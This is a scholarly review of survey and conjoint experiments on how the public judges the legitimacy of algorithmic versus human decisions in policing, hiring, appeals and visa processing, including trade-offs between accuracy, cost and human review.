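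Researchers most often suggest, usually as a conjecture, that people want human involvement because humans pay attention to the individual case. Kern and colleagues use this to explain why respondents wanted a human in hiring. They cite an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, whose participants explained their answers by mentioning human managers' skills and worrying that an algorithm would judge candidates in too standardised a way. The American results also fit this explanation, since humans had their largest advantage over a lone algorithm in school admissions, which concern individual applicants, and none in predicting crime across a city.

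An experiment on British policing found the reverse. For *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) surveyed 642 people in the United Kingdom in November 2020, a few months after the government had withdrawn school exam grades calculated by an algorithm. Half the participants read about a sergeant deciding whether to stop and search men who were behaving suspiciously, and the other half read about an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot. In both scenarios, the officer relied on either experience or an algorithm, and always chose to act.

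The researchers combined several answers into a trust score with an average of about zero and a standard deviation a little under 1. For stop and search, the method made almost no difference: trust was 0.12 when the sergeant used his own judgement and 0.10 when he used the algorithm. For deploying patrols to a hotspot, trust was 0.19 with the inspector's judgement and −0.41 with the algorithm. If people wanted a human mainly to look at the individual, the method should have mattered more for searching particular men than for deploying patrols.

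The same experiment is relevant to the third reason, that somebody must answer for the decision. A named officer made the decision in every version, so there was always a person to blame. Trust in the hotspot decision still fell by 0.6 points when the officer used an algorithm, and the lack of someone to blame cannot explain that drop.

It may still explain part of the penalty for full automation elsewhere, where no such person exists. A direct test could separate the effect of accountability from that of human review by comparing two versions of a refusal letter. In one, a named official would take responsibility for the software's decision without having examined the case. In the other, an anonymous official would have examined the case and agreed with the decision. If the first letter seemed more legitimate to people, it would mean that they mainly want someone to hold to account, and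 agencies could satisfy them with little effort. That added legitimacy would probably be undeserved, since the official's signature would not protect anyone from a wrong decision.

### When a human adds nothing

In the American policing case, people rated an officer alone (4.51) and an algorithm alone (4.50) almost the same. Combining the algorithm with an officer who always did his own analysis raised the rating to 5.02, so people seem to value human judgement as a check on the algorithm rather than as a replacement for it.

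British participants were also indifferent between a sergeant's judgement and an algorithm in stop and search. They rated the algorithm slightly fairer (0.05 against −0.06), but in the hotspot case they rated the inspector fairer (0.13 against −0.12). Hobson and colleagues write in their abstract that people see a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it, but they found no significant difference in fairness across the two cases combined.

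Both teams suspect that distrust of the police explains the results. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point to police brutality and the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Hobson and colleagues point to the well-documented racial disparities in British stop and search, which may make people more willing to let a machine take over. This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for the hotspot case, where a biased inspector could also do harm by sending patrols to the wrong neighbourhood. Nor does it fully fit the American case, which also concerned areas of a city and where the officer had no advantage.

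The seriousness of a decision does not reliably predict whether people want a human to make it. Hobson and colleagues suggest that people may see a decision about a whole area as more serious and so prefer a human. Kern and colleagues also suspect that high stakes make people want a human, as in prison release. But a Dutch study by Theo Araujo and colleagues found that people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe.

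The tax experiment offers better support for the distrust explanation, because Decuypere and Van de Vijver measured trust in the tax authorities. The more respondents trusted the authorities, the less they thought bias would be reduced by having software make the selection instead of auditors. This is a correlation, since trust can't be randomly assigned in a survey of this kind, but it is what one would expect if the value people place on human involvement depends on what they think of the humans involved.

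Earlier studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review suggest that the type of task also matters. In experiments by Rosanna Nagtegaal, public employees thought human decisions were fairer for complex tasks and automated ones fairer for simple tasks. In another study, students rated an algorithm as fairer and less biased than a human university admissions committee. In contrast, participants in the American school case clearly preferred the board to the algorithm. Evidence from China even suggests that human involvement can lower legitimacy.

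Police experiments have also found that the outcome of a decision can matter more than whether a person or an algorithm made it. In the British study, trust was 0.46 points higher when a search turned up suspicious items or patrols reduced crime than when they failed, and 0.31 points higher when the police relied on human judgement rather than an algorithm. Participants who had read about an algorithm were also more supportive of police algorithms afterwards, especially if the one they read about had worked. Some of the demand for human involvement may therefore weaken as people get used to systems that perform well.

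A researcher could test the distrust explanation properly by telling half the participants that an inquiry had found the local force biased, and the other half that it had found no bias. If distrust is the reason, the officer's advantage over the algorithm should shrink or disappear in the first group. Another version could replace the officer with a reviewer from outside the force. If that reviewer raised ratings where an officer did not, an agency with a poor reputation would do better to change who reviews its decisions than to add more of its own staff.

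## Which kinds of human review and appeal count?

An official can override the software before a decision takes effect. An appeal comes afterwards, only if the affected person asks for it, and a second official or a board usually decides it. A hearing lets the affected person speak before the decision is made, though in principle a machine could conduct the hearing and make the decision.

Unlike an override, an appeal or a hearing lets the person affected by a decision add information that is missing from the file. An agency could reasonably offer all three, but it can't assume that the public will see them as equally legitimate.

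### Overseers and appeal boards

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) compared an appeal with four other measures firms could take. They ran nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short vignettes in which a computer program chose advertisements or songs, took down videos, hired staff or paid insurance claims. In some surveys, the vignette added that the person concerned had learned one of five things: that a program made the decision, that the firm had done an impact assessment, that an outside company audited the program for bias every year, that the firm had hired a professional to oversee the decision, or that a review board would hear appeals. Respondents then rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100.

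Martin and Waldman's study of public policy used the same scale for decisions about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. Its 294 respondents read that the organisation had given notice of the program, hired a professional to oversee it, or done neither. The study did not test an appeal. The table shows how each measure compared with notice alone.

| Measure | Firms, outcome not stated | Firms, outcome stated | Public decisions |
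|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.54 | +8.33 | not tested |
| Professional overseer | −6.49 | −0.44 (not significant) | +11.08 |
| Annual outside audit | −3.01 | +2.96 | not tested |
| Impact assessment | −6.58 | −4.61 | not tested |
| Neither notice nor oversight | not tested | not tested | −23.02 |

For firms, only the appeal did better than notice in both surveys, and the gain was small. The 4.54-point gain would be about 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was statistically significant only because the survey collected 13,000 ratings. Notice did not seem to help either. Vignettes that mentioned one of the five measures averaged 18.58, while vignettes in another survey that mentioned none of them averaged 25.53.

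The appeal helped mainly when the decision went against the person. After a bad outcome, the average rating was −4.07 with no measure mentioned and 17.89 with an appeal. After a good outcome, the averages were 33.23 and 35.83, so the appeal narrowed the gap between bad and good outcomes but did not close it. These figures come from two surveys with different respondents, so the 22-point rise includes any effect of mentioning a safeguard at all. By a rough calculation from the later survey alone, the appeal still rated about 15 points above the average of the other four measures after a bad outcome.

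An appeal no longer scored significantly better than notice when the vignettes gave people a reason to object to the rule itself. In these two surveys, the program could base its decision partly on race or on the day of the week. Respondents may have doubted that a firm willing to use race would run an honest review board.

The overseer's effect is harder to explain, since nearly the same sentence lowered ratings for firms and raised them for public bodies. People may be more suspicious of a professional employed by a company. Another possible reason is that the public study told respondents how often the program was wrong, from 10% to 50% of the time, which gave them a reason to want an overseer, while the firm study did not mention errors. The effect also varied with the type of decision, since in the public study the overseer added 18.98 points for parole and 16.77 for policing, but only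 2.34 for potholes, which was not significant. A researcher could separate these explanations by using the same parole or hiring decision in every vignette and varying only who employs the overseer and whether respondents learn the error rate.

The 23-point gap between giving notice and providing neither notice nor oversight probably overstates the effect of a notice, because the vignette explicitly said that the organisation provided neither, which no agency would tell citizens in a letter. Respondents also rated the algorithm with oversight higher on average (8.94) than a separate group rated human decision-makers (−8.72). But the vignettes about human decision-makers mentioned no overseer, so this compares a decision with oversight to one without.

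### Supervising the software or deciding the case

A 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision-making*, separated the effects of explanation, human oversight and contestability (the chance to challenge a decision). According to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), the loan applicants in the experiment valued both explanations and contestability. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that contestability made the procedure seem fairer, but that Yurrita and her colleagues found no evidence that human oversight did.

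This may be because the human stepped in only when the software's confidence in its output was low, so an applicant whom the software rejected with high confidence got no human attention. However, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* cites another experiment that also found no significant difference from full automation, even though a human supervised every decision.

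People seem to value a human who decides more than one who supervises. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, participants considered the procedure as fair as one with a human judge alone, even if the human barely examined the case. This agrees with *Fair governance with humans and machines*, where officials who usually relied on the algorithm scored about as well as officials without one. The overseer in the study of public policy is an exception, since respondents valued him although they were not told that he made the decision.

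If people respond to a human having final authority, an official's signature may be enough to satisfy them. An appeal is harder to reduce to a formality because someone has to answer the complaint, though a reviewer can still dismiss complaints without reading them.

### What people see in a human reviewer

In 2025, Yurrita and a partly different team studied human involvement more closely, basing their study on a system from the city of Amsterdam. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out property, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a municipality searched for illegal holiday rentals. The software decided either alone or together with a human. The researchers also varied whether the software followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

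Participants rated the decision-maker's ability (whether it is competent), benevolence (whether it cares about the people affected) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles). A human and software together scored higher than software alone on ability and benevolence and, in an exploratory analysis, on integrity. The type of software and the source of its data had no clear effect of their own.

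Participants who thought the decision-maker more able and more principled also thought the process fairer. Involving a human may therefore make a decision seem fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able and principled. Perceived benevolence did not appear to play this role, which is surprising if people want a human mainly for compassion. However, the evidence is correlational, and participants' agreement with the rental policy may also have influenced how principled they thought the decision-maker was, since a landlord who opposes regulating holiday rentals may see little integrity in whoever enforces the rules.

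In this study, the decision-maker's "profile" means only whether a human took part. The study therefore doesn't show whether a senior official would seem more capable than a junior one, or whether an outside reviewer would seem more principled than the agency's own staff.

Two other studies examined whether it matters who the human is, with different results. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied who gives an account of a public decision made with AI and who receives it. Citizens considered humans more legitimate account-givers than the AI system, and preferred the officials who operate the system to its developers. (The abstract calls these people "account holders", but the comparison only makes sense if they give the account.) Citizens were also seen as more legitimate recipients than political leaders or experts. In contrast, Henrietta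 Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

The two results are compatible, because explaining a system to the public is different from reviewing a case. A benefits claimant may want an official to do the explaining but not mind who corrects her own file, as long as somebody does it soon. But the first result is a reason not to leave accountability to software companies or expert committees, even if they understand the system best.

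To appeal, people also need to know what they can challenge. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people contest a decision. She thinks this requires more than a reason for the result, because people may also want to challenge the case for building and using the system. For example, a landlord who knows the reason for a decision could show that the city had the wrong address. To argue that the system should not search rental listings at all, the landlord would need to know why the city adopted it. A board that reviews individual files can deal with the first complaint but probably not the second.

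### A hearing before a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a chance to speak matters when an algorithm makes the decision. In the first of two experiments, 1,710 Americans, sampled to resemble the national population, read about a man named John who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and was described as highly accurate in both cases.

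Half the participants read that John had a hearing. If an algorithm decided, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could then evaluate his "credibility and emotions". The researchers also varied whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. When this was possible, the fairness rating rose by 0.305 points on a scale from 1 to 7, about as much as it did with a hearing (0.297). Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the rating by 0.466 points.

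The effect of a hearing is less certain if we separate the two kinds of judge. These averages follow from the regression in the article:

| Who decides | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.21 | 4.68 |
| Algorithm | 3.91 | 4.04 |

A hearing before a human added 0.47 points, while one before an algorithm added 0.13, with a margin of error of about 0.27. From this experiment alone, the gain from the algorithm's hearing could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two gains (p = 0.08). Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran their second experiment to examine such interactions, and they conclude from the two together that a hearing makes both human and algorithmic decisions seem fairer.

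They call the practical consequence "algorithmic offsetting". An agency that decides thousands of small cases on paper lacks the resources to hear everyone, but software could take a statement from each person. If people rate an automated decision with a hearing about as highly as a human decision without one, automation need not make the agency seem less fair. In the first experiment the difference was 0.17 points in the human's favour, small enough to be due to chance. The offsetting depends on a comparison with an official who hears nobody, so an agency that now gives people a real hearing would still seem less fair if it automated that hearing.

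Participants also had to trust that the algorithm could listen. A claimant who speaks to a computer for ten minutes and then receives a standard refusal may conclude that her statement made no difference. Earlier research reviewed by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that participation must feel meaningful to people, and that speaking can even make a procedure seem less fair if what they say has little influence on the result.

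### Do people want the procedure or the correction?

Two main accounts explain why people value a chance to speak or appeal. In the instrumental account, which goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, people want some control over the result. In the intrinsic account, which E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed, people see a fair procedure as a sign that the authority respects them, and this matters to them even if the result stays the same. The best-known evidence for the intrinsic account is a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, in which people judged a procedure fairer when they had a chance to speak, even when that chance came too late to change the decision.

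Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's results tend to support the first account. The advantage of human judges was more closely related to beliefs about their accuracy and thoroughness than to beliefs about whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, however, found that perceived accuracy explained only part of the differences in fairness between their procedures. Both analyses rely on correlations between participants' answers, so neither can establish which account is right. A stronger test varies the procedure and the error rate independently.

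Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt ran a conjoint experiment on hiring by private employers, where applicants can go elsewhere, unlike people dealing with government. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers, who each compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would prefer to be judged by. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The systems also differed in who made the decision, whether applicants received an explanation, could ask for a human from the start or could have a human review a rejection, and whether an independent body audited the system for bias.

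If people value an appeal because it corrects errors, they should value it more when the system makes more errors. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that respondents chose a system, and how that effect changed between the lowest and highest error rates.

| Feature | Average effect (percentage points) | Change in effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides, with AI advice or screening | 27.2 | −4.6 |
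| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human evaluation on request from the start | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

The value people placed on the appeal hardly changed with the error rate, rising by only 0.1 points between 10% and 30% (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.2). If an appeal reverses a fixed share of wrongful rejections, it reverses three times as many at the higher rate. If people valued it only for that, an average effect of 15.6 points would mean about 7.8 points at a 10% error rate and 23.4 at 30%, a rise of 15.6.

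The researchers decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points in either direction as negligible, because a result close to zero often means only that a study was too small. The confidence intervals for the appeal, the request for a human and the audit all lie within that range, which is positive evidence that their value depends little on the error rate. Human involvement did not meet this criterion. Its effect was slightly smaller at the highest error rate, whereas it should have been larger if people valued human involvement for correcting errors. Whether that drop is statistically significant depends on the statistical model.

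Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. They also mention that respondents may doubt that an appeal works well at an employer that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because 92% correctly answered a question about whether the error rate had varied, and cutting that rate from 30% to 10% moved choices by 28.5 points.

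People may also have an instrumental motive unrelated to errors, since a rejected applicant may want a second chance even if the first decision was right. An appeal is then worth something to anyone who might lose, however accurate the system is. This would also explain why the appeal in the study of firms helped a great deal after a bad outcome and hardly at all after a good one. The intrinsic account explains this pattern less well, since a respectful procedure should please winners too. A researcher could test the second-chance motive by telling respondents what share of all applicants the system rejects and how many it rejects wrongly. If people mainly want a second chance, the value of an appeal should rise with the overall rejection rate but not with the number of wrongful rejections.

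Respondents also had to choose one of the two systems, even if they thought both illegitimate. A separate question asked whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, and the average answer was 2.85 out of 5. Their intention to apply to such employers was higher, at 3.24. A job seeker can therefore prefer a system with an appeal, and apply through it, without believing that it should make the decision at all. People who depend on a public benefit have even less choice, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of what they think of the procedure.

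### Tested features and assumed ones

Researchers have tested whether people respond to the offer of an appeal, a hearing, a human having the final say, and who is accountable for a system. They know less about how these compare in public decisions. Of these studies, only the hiring experiment compared a human decision with an appeal and found that the human decision mattered more. The study of public policy did not include appeals, and the study that did was about firms. Nobody has yet shown two groups the same visa refusal and told one that an official could have overridden the software and the other that the applicant can appeal.

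The vignettes also omit most of what makes an appeal useful. Respondents learned that a review board existed, but not whether it was independent of the firm, how long a review took, what it cost or how often it changed a decision. The hiring experiment likewise offered human review without any delay or effort. Lawyers and designers generally assume that a reviewer should be independent, examine the case before seeing the software's recommendation and be able to suspend a harmful decision during the review. These are good assumptions about how to correct errors, but none of the experiments varied these features, so their effect on perceived legitimacy is unknown.

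The success rate of appeals would be the most revealing feature to vary in an experiment. Some respondents could read that half of all appeals succeed, others that one in a hundred succeeds, and a third group only that an appeal is available. If all three groups gave similar legitimacy ratings, an agency could gain perceived legitimacy from an appeal that almost never helps anyone. If ratings were much lower in the group told that one in a hundred succeeds, publishing the success rate would give agencies a reason to make their appeals work.

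## Do people trade procedure for speed, cost and accuracy?

Software saves an agency money partly by reducing paid staff hours, but people say they want human attention. Most experiments on transparency and human review don't show this conflict because they offer the safeguards for free. To find out what people would give up, researchers have to describe the gains from automation alongside the losses, or put a price on each safeguard.

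### Efficient but out of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes the conflict in terms of principal-agent theory, which social scientists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as a contractor. The agent knows more about the work, and the principal can't fully monitor it. Here the AI system is the agent and the public is the ultimate principal. Software has no interests of its own, so it won't neglect the work as a contractor might, but biased data or a badly specified goal can still make it act against the principal's wishes.

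Wuttke and colleagues expect three problems. The principal may be unable to tell how the system reaches its decisions (assessability). An agency that has dismissed its experienced staff may be unable to go back (dependency). And people may have no practical way to challenge a decision (contestability). All three tend to get worse as the system becomes more capable, which can lead to what they call "failure by success". Early gains in efficiency encourage governments to automate more, the three problems grow and become visible, and the public loses the trust that the gains had produced.

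Their experiment tested part of this argument. The 1,198 respondents came from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey participants, and resembled the British population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read three descriptions, of tax administration, welfare benefits and decisions on bail, and each description came in one of five versions at random. In the welfare case, the versions were:

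- officials process applications by hand, which takes four to six weeks, and they sometimes overlook documents or contradict one another;
- an AI system processes them in days, applies the same criteria to everyone and costs less;
- the same system, but the agency has laid off so many officials that the rest can't find the cause of its errors or return to the old procedure (dependency);
- the same system, but overworked officials approve most of its decisions without real review, and appeals go to an AI first (contestability);
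- the same system, but nobody knows its criteria, its developer refuses to disclose them, and critics suspect it of treating some groups unfairly (assessability).

After each description, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense that they and the country were losing control over important decisions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings for the first version and how much the averages for the other versions differed from them, with the three cases combined.

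| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| AI, benefits and poor contestability | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | −0.55 | +1.29 |

The efficient system raised trust but made people feel less in control. Adding any one of the problems lowered trust by about one point compared with the benefits alone, which more than cancelled the gain. With a problem added, between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

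Wuttke and colleagues describe these effects as robust across the three cases, but the fall in trust was smaller for welfare. Trust fell by only 0.24 points when the text described dependency and 0.20 when it described problems with contestability, and neither fall was statistically significant. Describing only the benefits also raised trust more for welfare (0.67 points) than for tax (0.41) or bail (0.38). People may tolerate more problems in a system that pays a family in days instead of weeks, although the differences between the cases could be due to chance. The sense of lost control rose by more than a point in all three cases, whichever problem the text described.

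The half-point gain in trust comes partly from the comparison, because respondents compared good software with the slow, inconsistent officials in the first version. One of the two statements used to measure trust was also that the government makes "quick and good decisions", and respondents had just read that the software was quick. An agency whose staff already work fast should expect a smaller gain.

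The descriptions of the problems also contain more than their labels suggest. The version about assessability includes suspicions of discrimination, and the one about dependency includes layoffs and errors that had already happened. In the tax case, the version about contestability ends by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Because these texts read like news reports of a scandal, people's responses to them are good evidence of how they would react to one, but weaker evidence of how much they mind opacity in a system that has caused no trouble.

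The most important limitation for the question of trade-offs is that no version combined the efficient system with adequate safeguards. Wuttke and colleagues call the benefits "inseparable" from a loss of perceived control. But the version that described only the benefits didn't say whether staff could still step in or whether anyone could appeal, so respondents had to guess. In a pre-test with 301 other people, those who read only about the benefits were more inclined, by 0.81 points, to think that the government could no longer function without AI, although the text didn't mention this. A sixth version that added experienced staff and a human appeal to the benefits would show whether the loss of control comes from efficiency or from what people assume goes with it.

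A single survey also can't show change over time, which "failure by success" predicts. The experiment compared people who read different texts within the same few days. It shows that learning about the problems lowers trust, but not that wider use will make the public aware of them. Familiarity could instead make people more comfortable, as it seemed to do in the British policing experiment. A fairer test would be to interview the same people before an agency automates and again several years later. *New development* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to governments' use of AI agents and predicts a similar drift in delegation, but this is also a theoretical argument.

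### What a visa system's features are worth

The efficient system in that survey was faster, cheaper and more consistent, so the results can't show which of these benefits people cared about. A conjoint experiment can separate them. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Respondents chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas, then between pairs for parking permits. Some read that local officials had little discretion over parking permits, and others read that officials had a lot.

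The table shows how much each change altered the probability that respondents chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | not offered | not offered |
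| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm is unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human share of the decision rises from 0% to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 (not significant) |

Horvath and colleagues conclude that accuracy and cost influenced people more than human involvement, transparency or data sharing did. That is right for those features, but the right to appeal is also a procedural safeguard, and losing it mattered more than ten points of accuracy in every column. Respondents seem to have cared a good deal about procedure, even though whether a human made the first decision mattered rather little to them.

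Even this result may understate how much people value a human, because the experiment varied how much the administrator decided but never removed the administrator. In every system, "an administrator processes the application", including those in which the algorithm made 100% of the decision. The American hiring experiment did compare a human decision with an automated one, and there the human decision mattered more than the appeal.

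For parking permits that involve much discretion, respondents appeared to prefer a human share of 25% to a larger one. Horvath and colleagues describe this as a preference for limiting human input, but the 25% share's 4-point advantage over full automation is significant only at the 10% level, so the result needs replication before permit offices rely on it.

Respondents also rated how fair each system was, and cost affected these ratings much less than it affected their choices. For visas, raising the cost to £1,000 reduced the probability of choosing a system by 20 percentage points, while removing the appeal reduced it by 9, but the two changes had the same effect on fairness ratings. People apparently chose cheaper systems without thinking them much fairer. Reporting only choices can therefore make efficiency look more important to legitimacy than it is.

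### The price of a human decision

These estimates allow a rough calculation of what would make up for the loss of human involvement. Suppose that administrators make 75% of each visa decision and the Home Office hands all of it to an algorithm that is right 80% of the time. Respondents become 4 points less likely to choose the system. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% makes them 8 points more likely to choose it, or 0.8 points for each percentage point of accuracy. The improvement that offsets the loss is therefore

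4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 percentage points.

On average, respondents would choose a fully automated system that is right 85% of the time about as often as a mostly human one whose algorithm is right 80% of the time. The estimates have standard errors of about one point, so the accuracy difference that makes the two equally popular could be roughly 2 to 8 points. The calculation also assumes that each added point of accuracy between 80% and 90% has the same effect on respondents' choices.

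By the same method, offsetting the loss of the appeal would take a much bigger improvement, of about 11 percentage points. The increase from 80% to 90% offsets 8 of the 9 points lost, and slightly less than one further percentage point offsets the rest.

The trade-off with cost is less stable because it depends on the price range. Between £10 and £100, each extra pound lowers the probability of choosing a system by about 0.09 percentage points (8 ÷ 90), so a saving of £45 per application would offset the loss of human involvement. Between £100 and £1,000, each extra pound lowers it by only about 0.013 points (12 ÷ 900), so the saving would have to be £300. It is also unclear who pays, because the article's list of features gives the cost to the applicant, but its example of what respondents saw gives the cost to the government.

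The value respondents placed on human involvement barely changed with the algorithm's accuracy, like that of the appeal in the hiring experiment. Respondents knew how accurate the algorithm was but not how accurate the administrators were. If they had assumed that administrators are always right, they should have valued human involvement much more alongside a poor algorithm, because a 75% human share would have raised the accuracy of the whole system from 80% to 95% with the worst algorithm and hardly at all with the best.

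Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make up for other faults, such as high cost or no way to appeal. Of the 66 combinations they tested, only one was significant at the 5% level: people minded an expensive parking permit somewhat less when humans did most of the deciding. Chance alone would produce about three significant results. An agency can't count on human involvement to make a costly or inaccurate system acceptable.

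### Burglaries predicted and burglaries missed

König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) put the case for performance more strongly in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*. More than 3,000 people in Germany took part in two conjoint experiments. In the first, they chose ten times between two algorithms that predict where burglars will strike, and they could also choose to have no algorithm. The algorithms differed in four respects:

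- who understood or examined the system (only the software company, the police as well, or independent experts who tested it thoroughly);
- whether the people concerned had no part in its design, gave their opinions or gave their consent;
- how many of every 100 burglaries it predicted (5, 10 or 15);
- what it cost each household a year (€6, €12 or €18).

Effectiveness influenced respondents most. They valued the police being able to understand the system about as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries in every 100. They preferred an opaque algorithm designed without participation to no algorithm if it predicted 10 burglaries in 100 at the lowest price. König and colleagues conclude that people will give up transparency and participation for small gains in effectiveness.

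Whether the gains are small depends on the starting point. An algorithm that predicts 5 burglaries in 100 would have to predict 9.5, almost twice as many, to make up for its opacity. The real systems that König and colleagues used as a guide predict between 5% and 10%. Relative to those rates, respondents required a large gain in accuracy to make up for less transparency.

Another limitation is that the measure of effectiveness ignores false alarms. It is the true positive rate, the share of actual burglaries that the algorithm predicts, so software that marked every street as dangerous would score 100%. The researchers left out false alarms to keep the task simple, but respondents might have valued scrutiny more if they had seen how often the police would patrol a street unnecessarily.

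It made no clear difference to respondents whether the police merely understood the algorithm or independent experts tested it. Independent testing protects much better against bias, so perceived legitimacy is a poor guide here to which safeguard an agency should choose.

*Algorithms in the public sector*, a related paper by Wenzelburger, König and colleagues from the same group, reports that an algorithm's objective performance affects acceptance much less than people's trust in the organisation using it and the importance they attach to the problem it addresses. This finding is compatible with the previous one, because performance can matter more than an algorithm's other features but less than what people think of the police.

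### Error rates and the choice of judge

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) uses "efficiency" to mean avoiding harmful mistakes, not speed or administrative savings. In pretrial release decisions, these mistakes are crimes by people released in error and the detention of people who posed little risk. In bank lending, they are defaults and the rejection of reliable borrowers. "Fairness" means that the rate of wrongful detention or rejection is the same for white people and for minorities, not that the procedure is fair.

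The 9,030 American respondents, surveyed in 2022, each made ten choices between decision-makers in one of the two settings. Some compared two humans, some two algorithms and some a human with an algorithm. The next table shows how much each kind of error lowered the probability of choosing a decision-maker, per percentage point and over the whole range that respondents could see. The whole-range figures are the published estimates multiplied by the width of the range.

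| Kind of error | Release: per point | Release: whole range | Loans: per point | Loans: whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes or defaults | −1.1 | −44 | −4.3 | −43 |
| Minorities wrongly detained or rejected | −0.8 | −32 | −3.6 | −36 |
| White people wrongly detained or rejected | −0.6 | −24 | −2.6 | −26 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.2 | −8 | −0.8 | −8 |

People cared most about crimes and defaults, then about wrongful decisions, and least about the gap in error rates between the groups. But when asked directly about release decisions, more of them named equal error rates as their top priority (26%) than low rates of wrongful detention (20%). They may have said what they thought they ought to say. The survey also made the gap easy to overlook, because respondents had to work it out from the two groups' rates. However, Bansak and Paulson found that people who spent longer on the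 survey gave the gap no more weight, which is some evidence against inattention as the explanation.

When respondents chose between a human and an algorithm whose error rates were equal on average, they chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for release decisions and 4.3 for loans. This comparison is the only part of the experiment that concerns procedure. Bansak and Paulson calculate that respondents would choose an algorithm as often as a judge if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 percentage points lower.

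That figure looks too high. A gap of 7.6 points means respondents chose the judge about 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%. Each point the algorithm gains is one the judge loses, so the algorithm needs only 3.8 more points to reach 50%. Each percentage point of crime changes the algorithm's share by 1.1 points, so a crime rate about 3.5 points lower would close the gap. With either figure, the preference for a human is modest compared with the effect of the error rates, which ranged from 10% to 50%.

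### Why the menu matters

The weights in any conjoint experiment depend on the range of values tested, so these studies can't be reliably combined to rank everything people care about. Effectiveness had the largest effect in the burglary experiment partly because it varied by ten percentage points. Each point added 0.15 units to an algorithm's attractiveness, so the full range added 1.5 units, compared with about 0.7 for transparency. If effectiveness had varied by only two points, it would have added 0.3 units, less than transparency, with no change in anyone's preferences.

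People may also judge a number by where it falls among the numbers they have seen, a problem that arithmetic can't correct. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, error rates varied over 40 percentage points for release decisions and 10 for loans, but each point mattered about four times as much for loans. The effects over the whole range were therefore almost identical for the two decisions, for all four kinds of error. It would be a strange coincidence if Americans' real concern about each point differed by the same factor as the ranges, so respondents probably saw the top of each range as bad and the bottom as good.

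The British experiment has a similar pattern. Raising the price from £10 to £100 led to a drop of 18 points for a parking permit system but only 8 for a visa system. £100 was the highest price for parking permits, whereas some visas cost £1,000. But £100 is also a lot for a parking permit and not much for a visa, so this evidence is less clear.

In their second experiment, König and colleagues varied how well the algorithms performed but kept the width of the range the same. Some respondents saw algorithms that caught 5% to 15% of burglaries or skin cancer cases, and others saw algorithms that caught 85% to 95%. Respondents would give up about 4 percentage points of effectiveness for transparency in the low range and more than 6 in the high one. People can be choosier about procedure when every algorithm on offer works well.

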